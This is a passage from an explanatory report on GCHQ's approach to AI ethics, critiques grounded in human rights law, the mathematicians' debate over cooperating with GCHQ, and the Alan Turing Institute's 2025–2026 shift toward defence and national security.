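Soon after the paper appeared, about:intel, a website on intelligence and surveillance, published a response that welcomed GCHQ's openness but raised two objections. The first was that GCHQ had put a vague ethical approach ahead of human rights law. GCHQ describes fairness as something "we all know when we experience it", which leaves room for developers to build their own beliefs into a system. Human rights law has established definitions of harm, decades of court decisions and ways for victims to seek a remedy. The critics accepted a role for ethics but thought human rights law should provide the overall framework.

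GCHQ's paper cites the Human Rights Act and the European Convention on Human Rights, and states that privacy is a fundamental right. It also describes the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, where people can seek redress if they believe an agency has used covert powers against them unlawfully. The objection is therefore overstated if it means that GCHQ replaced law with ethics. It is more convincing on discrimination, which GCHQ discusses mainly as an ethical problem even though discrimination can also violate people's rights.

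The second objection concerned necessity. Under European human rights law, an interference with privacy must be "necessary in a democratic society". GCHQ explains necessity to analysts as a question of whether they could reasonably get the information by other means. The critics pointed out that a tool might be the only way to learn something and still be unacceptable in a democracy.

GCHQ partly meets this objection through its separate test of proportionality. It states in its passage on interception warrants that the need for the outcome must outweigh the effect on "privacy or other rights". That test would rule out some tools even if they were the only way to get information. But in the passage on AI, GCHQ mentions only the balance between intrusiveness and value. An analyst following that passage could consider privacy carefully and overlook the effect on free expression or the right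 to protest.

The critics proposed human rights impact assessments, which would examine the full range of rights before GCHQ used a system. The Turing's Stakeholder Impact Assessment already included questions about privacy, personal autonomy and equal treatment under the law. GCHQ had left out this assessment, which was the part of the guide closest to what the critics wanted. A human rights assessment would still require judgement, and the critics acknowledged that it is difficult to turn court rulings on past cases into rules for future ones.

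### What happened after 2021

GCHQ described the AI Ethical Code of Practice as an internal policy with supporting guidance on techniques. It was probably intended for staff, and it is unclear whether GCHQ has published any version. The code was supposed to contain the standards that developers had to meet, so without it the public can see the Turing's influence on GCHQ's language but not on its working rules. The Turing has since developed its own guidance framework into a series of eight workbooks for the public sector.

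According to Babuta and colleagues, IPCO's annual report for 2018 found that GCHQ analysts' reasons for searching bulk data met the required standard. This suggests that GCHQ took written justifications seriously before it published the paper. But the finding was about searches by analysts and came before the new commitments on AI, so it cannot show how well those commitments have worked.

CETaS, the Turing's policy research centre, later published *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), which developed a framework for assessing whether the intrusion from automated analysis is proportionate. Janjeva and Oswald had also worked on the RUSI study, so research that GCHQ first commissioned from RUSI continued inside the Turing. Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow was the senior research consultant, according to the university's *UofG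 researcher co-authors report on privacy intrusion and national security*. UKAuthority reported that the team interviewed people in government, national security and law enforcement, as well as outside legal experts.

CETaS intended the framework for agencies with legal powers to intrude on private lives. It addresses a gap in the 2021 paper, where GCHQ promises to balance intrusion against value but gives no method. The framework is a proposal by researchers, and its publication does not show that GCHQ uses it. It also comes from the Turing, which GCHQ supports, and this raises the question of how freely the institute can criticise a partner.

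GCHQ had hoped for wide public debate, but a study published alongside a CETaS event in 2025 found that public awareness of the security agencies' work was low. Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, chaired the panel that discussed the study, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*. The article also raised the concern that AI could let investigations cover far more people, even if a tool intruded less on each one.

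Some of what GCHQ wrote about AI's limits is now out of date. In 2021 it said that AI could handle only "very limited, tightly-defined problems", and then only with human support. General-purpose models can now translate, write software, analyse images and reason about unfamiliar problems, and AI agents can complete long tasks with little supervision. Other warnings still apply. Models can reflect skewed data, attackers can mislead them, and nobody can fully explain how the largest ones reach their conclusions. Individual terrorist attacks also remain hard to predict because there are too few past cases to learn from, which more capable models do not change.

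These advances also affect the safeguards. GCHQ's privacy assessments assume that it trains a system on its own data and then uses it. If GCHQ buys a general-purpose model, a company has already done most of the training on data GCHQ did not choose, so GCHQ's first assessment would cover only any further training or testing with operational data. GCHQ also justified having people make decisions about individuals partly by saying that AI was "not yet sophisticated enough" to make them independently. That reason weakens as models improve. Accountability is a stronger reason, because an analyst, unlike software, can answer to IPCO or a court for a decision.

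## Can the Turing serve GCHQ and remain an open, independent institute?

The Turing can work for GCHQ and still publish and criticise freely, but there are few published rules that outsiders can use to check that it does. Mathematicians raised the main ethical objections between the 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance and the institute's opening. Since July 2025 the argument has mostly been about ministers, who have used the institute's dependence on public money to steer it towards defence and security. Public accounts of that change do not show that GCHQ asked for it.

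### The mathematicians' objections

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about mass surveillance by the NSA and GCHQ. In April 2014 Tom Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, asked in the London Mathematical Society's newsletter whether mathematicians should cooperate with GCHQ. He complained that the profession had largely ignored the scandal, although GCHQ was one of the UK's largest employers of mathematicians. He concluded only that people and institutions could choose whether to cooperate.

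Richard Pinch and Malcolm MacCallum, two mathematicians associated with GCHQ, replied. Pinch objected to what he called "a range of allegations of unethical and unlawful conduct". He also quoted Iain Lobban, then GCHQ's director, as saying that his staff would walk out if asked to snoop. MacCallum pointed to 34 terrorist plots that he said the intelligence agencies had thwarted.

Leinster (2014) answered them that June in a blog post with the same title as his article. By its own account, GCHQ intercepted more than 50 billion "communication events" a day, and it had secretly collected webcam images from millions of people it did not suspect of any crime. The figure of 34 plots came from Andrew Parker, then head of MI5. Parker had credited the police as well as the agencies, included one or two plots that simply failed, and not attributed any of the successes to mass surveillance.

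Leinster accepted targeted surveillance within careful legal limits, so the disagreement was about collecting everyone's data in bulk. Neither of his opponents discussed the leaked documents, and he thought they were probably forbidden to. They were therefore asking other mathematicians to trust GCHQ without being able to show why they should.

Part of Leinster's case is now dated. He criticised GCHQ's oversight, which a parliamentary committee had called "not fit for purpose". Parliament has since passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and IPCO now audits the agencies. But the Act permits bulk collection under warrant, so anyone who objects to bulk collection itself still has the same reason to refuse.

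Leinster wrote before the Turing existed, but some of his concerns apply to its work. He knew mathematicians who spent summers or sabbaticals at GCHQ and later regretted it, because they had not realised they were helping an agency of mass surveillance. MacCallum conceded that GCHQ shares information internally only with people who need it. A visitor may therefore solve an abstract problem without learning what it is for, and so could a doctoral student on one of the Turing's GCHQ internships.

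In his *Talk at Edinburgh Filmhouse* that December, Leinster argued that algorithms can invade privacy far more than human eavesdroppers can. Nobody could read 50 billion communications a day, but software can record and analyse who calls whom. Finding patterns in large networks is an ordinary problem in data science, and GCHQ can use any method that Turing researchers publish. Open publication therefore addresses the objection to secrecy but does little to address the objection about complicity.

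In *Sums for spooks* (2018), Michael Harris took a more resigned view. Harris, a number theorist, had helped found a seminar that met in London and Paris. At its conference dinner in 2017, he learned that the seminar was receiving money from the Heilbronn Institute, which GCHQ had set up in Bristol in 2005. Harris thought practically every source of research money was tainted, including gifts from billionaires, and that refusing the money would not change the world. But he also thought researchers had an obligation to speak out when others used their work destructively. By that standard, taking GCHQ's money is acceptable only if the Turing's staff remain free to criticise GCHQ in public.

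### What the published rules cover

Leinster wanted heads of mathematics departments to consult their staff openly before working with GCHQ, and suggested that departments write their own ethical policies. Imperial College, King's College and University College London had set up joint research posts with the Heilbronn Institute. In at least one case, nobody had consulted the department about the ethics, which later caused anger. University College London became one of the Turing's founders the following year.

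GCHQ's 2015 notice includes the aim of working on methods for open and commercial use, which is the nearest thing to a published limit on the Turing's work with GCHQ. The notice contains no procedure for ethics review, checks before publication or turning down a project. The Turing's trustees must also ensure that its work serves the public benefit, which could be a reason to refuse some requests. It is unclear whether they have specific rules for security projects or have ever refused one.

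An independent panel identified a related gap when it examined the Turing between May and December 2023 for EPSRC, the institute's main public funder. The *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) found that nobody had defined how the Turing should work on the government's behalf. The panel wrote that a national institute should be "independent and impartial", with a board able to protect that impartiality. It should also have a clear register of interests and a clear role towards government, whether as an adviser or as a body that carries out commissioned research.

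At the Turing, CETaS advises on how agencies should use AI, while the institute's engineers build software for national security partners. The distinction matters for GCHQ because an adviser may need to tell an agency that its plan is bad, while a contractor is paid to deliver it.

The panel recommended that public funding continue, with at least £15 million a year for core costs, if the Turing reformed its governance and produced clearer plans for its strategy, business and finances. It also supported the institute's new strategy, which had already made defence and national security one of three priorities, alongside the environment and health, before ministers intervened.

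### The letter of July 2025

In early July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's chair, Douglas Gurr. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reports that Kyle acknowledged the institute's independence but wanted it to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" under leaders who reflected that focus. Sovereign capabilities are technologies that a country can use without depending on others. According to Computer Weekly, Kyle wrote that the institute's other work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

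UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025) reports that Kyle asked for stronger relationships with the country's "security, defence, and intelligence communities". GCHQ is part of the intelligence community, but Kyle did not single out any agency in that request.

The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that Kyle linked further government investment to the delivery of his vision. Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports employees' allegation that he went further and threatened to withdraw funding unless the institute did more defence research. The condition on future money is better documented than the threat, but either would have been hard to resist for an institute that relied heavily on a five-year, £100 million public settlement.

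The Turing's leaders seemed reluctant to go as far as Kyle wanted. Gurr wrote that the institute would "step up at a time of national need" but that defence should not be its "sole focus", according to Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*. An opinion article in UnHerd that August said Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, had told staff they did not plan to change the institute's focus. It also said academics were calling the letter an attack on their freedom.

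On 15 August Gurr and Innes publicly agreed to do more defence work, which they called "our duty" at a time of national need. They also promised that senior managers and trustees would have closer ties with people working on defence, national security and sovereign AI, Times Higher Education reported. Work on health and the environment would continue where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders.

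Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, after months of unrest over job cuts and cancelled projects. Staff had also complained to the Charity Commission, accusing the leaders of misusing public funds and failing to deliver the institute's mission. According to *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* (Horton, 2025), Gurr later said that a third party had investigated every concern and found no substance in any of them, although the commission's own inquiry was still open. The complaints were about how the institute was run and which priorities it chose, not about GCHQ or surveillance.

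The programme the Turing launched in October 2025 was a compromise. It kept all three priorities, with projects on weather and sea ice forecasting and on computer models of individual patients' hearts. Its main defence project would develop AI tools to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks. The Turing also planned to work more closely with defence and security bodies on securing AI systems, protective sensing and assessing strategic threats. By then it had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit the new direction, so it probably cancelled fewer than 78.

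### The reviews of 2026 and a new chief executive

UKRI published the results of a midterm review on 2 April 2026, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026). The reviewers found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They wanted a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". This went further than the October programme, and much further than the 2024 review, whose panel supported three priorities.

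The other recommendations could also affect the Turing's independence. UKRI wanted the institute to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny, which would give outsiders more chance to challenge its work. But if a larger share of projects were secret, outside scientists could examine less of that work unless some of them had security clearance. UKRI also called for important stakeholders to be represented on the board, but did not say which ones. If they included a security agency, that agency would gain a formal say in the institute's direction, which GCHQ has never had as a strategic partner.

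Both leaders who had answered Kyle had left by the time the new mission took shape. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'* reports that Gurr left around the time of the review to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, and that George Williamson was to become chief executive in May. Williamson had run His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which builds gadgets for British spy agencies and is separate from GCHQ despite its similar name. He knew the agencies as customers, but his appointment does not show that GCHQ chose him.

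In October 2026 Williamson told the Guardian that national resilience would be the institute's main focus, from protecting critical systems to detecting disinformation backed by foreign states (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). He argued that Britain should not depend solely on AI systems that it could not inspect or control, or that others could switch off. Such a cut-off had already happened in June, when the United States temporarily blocked foreign access to the most advanced models from Anthropic, an American AI company.

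Williamson accepted that the Turing could not match the budgets of the largest AI companies. It could instead build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use. This would suit an open institute better than contract work for an agency, provided that the Turing let outside researchers examine the models. He said national security was among the fields that now relied on AI, so GCHQ might benefit from the models too, but he did not present them as a project for GCHQ.

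A more favourable assessment followed on 30 November. Reviewers found that the institute was on the right trajectory and making "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The article calls the review both an "academic review" and a midterm review, but the identity of the reviewers is unclear. UKRI had asked the Turing for a plan by September, to be followed by an independent assessment. This review may be that assessment or a later stage of the April review, which UKRI had also called a midterm review. Value for taxpayers is a separate question from whether security partners are satisfied with the institute or whether it is independent of them.

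### The arguments for and against the refocus

Supporters of the change thought the Turing had spread itself too thin. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, complained that it had worked on everything from health to ethics while ignoring defence and national security. It was wrong about defence and national security, since the Turing had run a defence programme since 2017 and earned about a quarter of its income from government contracts by 2025. The complaint about breadth is more convincing. Some people told the 2024 panel that a single university could have done some of the institute's research, though others said the opposite.

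Security research is a reasonable answer to that criticism. A national institute can keep a team of vetted engineers and build long relationships with several agencies, which most university departments would find difficult. Patrick Vallance, a science minister, defended the move from a broad portfolio to "a more focused model" in a written answer to Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). His department also argued that an institute so reliant on public funding should expect the government to have "some kind of input".

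Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, did not object to defence work itself, but thought that making it almost the institute's only subject would be "a perversion" of the original mission, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). He wanted the Turing to give the government "dispassionate advice" on the ethics and regulation of AI. An employee argued that AI is valuable because it applies to so many fields, so a national institute should work on several national priorities.

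Senior managers allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in the Turing's work on digital society and policy. If that work shrinks, GCHQ could also lose a source of independent advice on ethics. The ethics guide GCHQ used for its 2021 paper came from the Turing's Public Policy Programme, which had no need to please an intelligence agency. An institute that got most of its money from security bodies would have a reason to soften its criticism of them, even if they didn't ask it to.

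Ministers are entitled to decide what research the state pays for, and the trustees were entitled to accept their terms. But nobody has set out how the Turing will protect its critical and advisory work once security becomes its main business. In October 2025, peers asked the government how it would protect funding for non-defence research from the new cyber-defence programme. In *Alan Turing Institute*, Lloyd (2025) began her reply with Kyle's proposals and said the reforms would build on the institute's existing strengths.

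### GCHQ's part in the change

GCHQ could make its wishes known, since strategic partners sit on a board that advises the Turing on its research. But the published passages of Kyle's letter, the Turing's reply and UKRI's account of its review do not show that GCHQ asked for the refocus. Blythe Crawford, the Turing's outside adviser on defence, national security and intelligence in autumn 2025, was a former Royal Air Force commander.

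GCHQ will probably benefit. The project to protect critical infrastructure falls within the NCSC's field, and closer relationships with the intelligence agencies would make it easier for GCHQ to propose research and find recruits. No such gains have been recorded so far. The growth in the Turing's government contract income up to March 2025 came before Kyle's letter, so the letter cannot have caused it.
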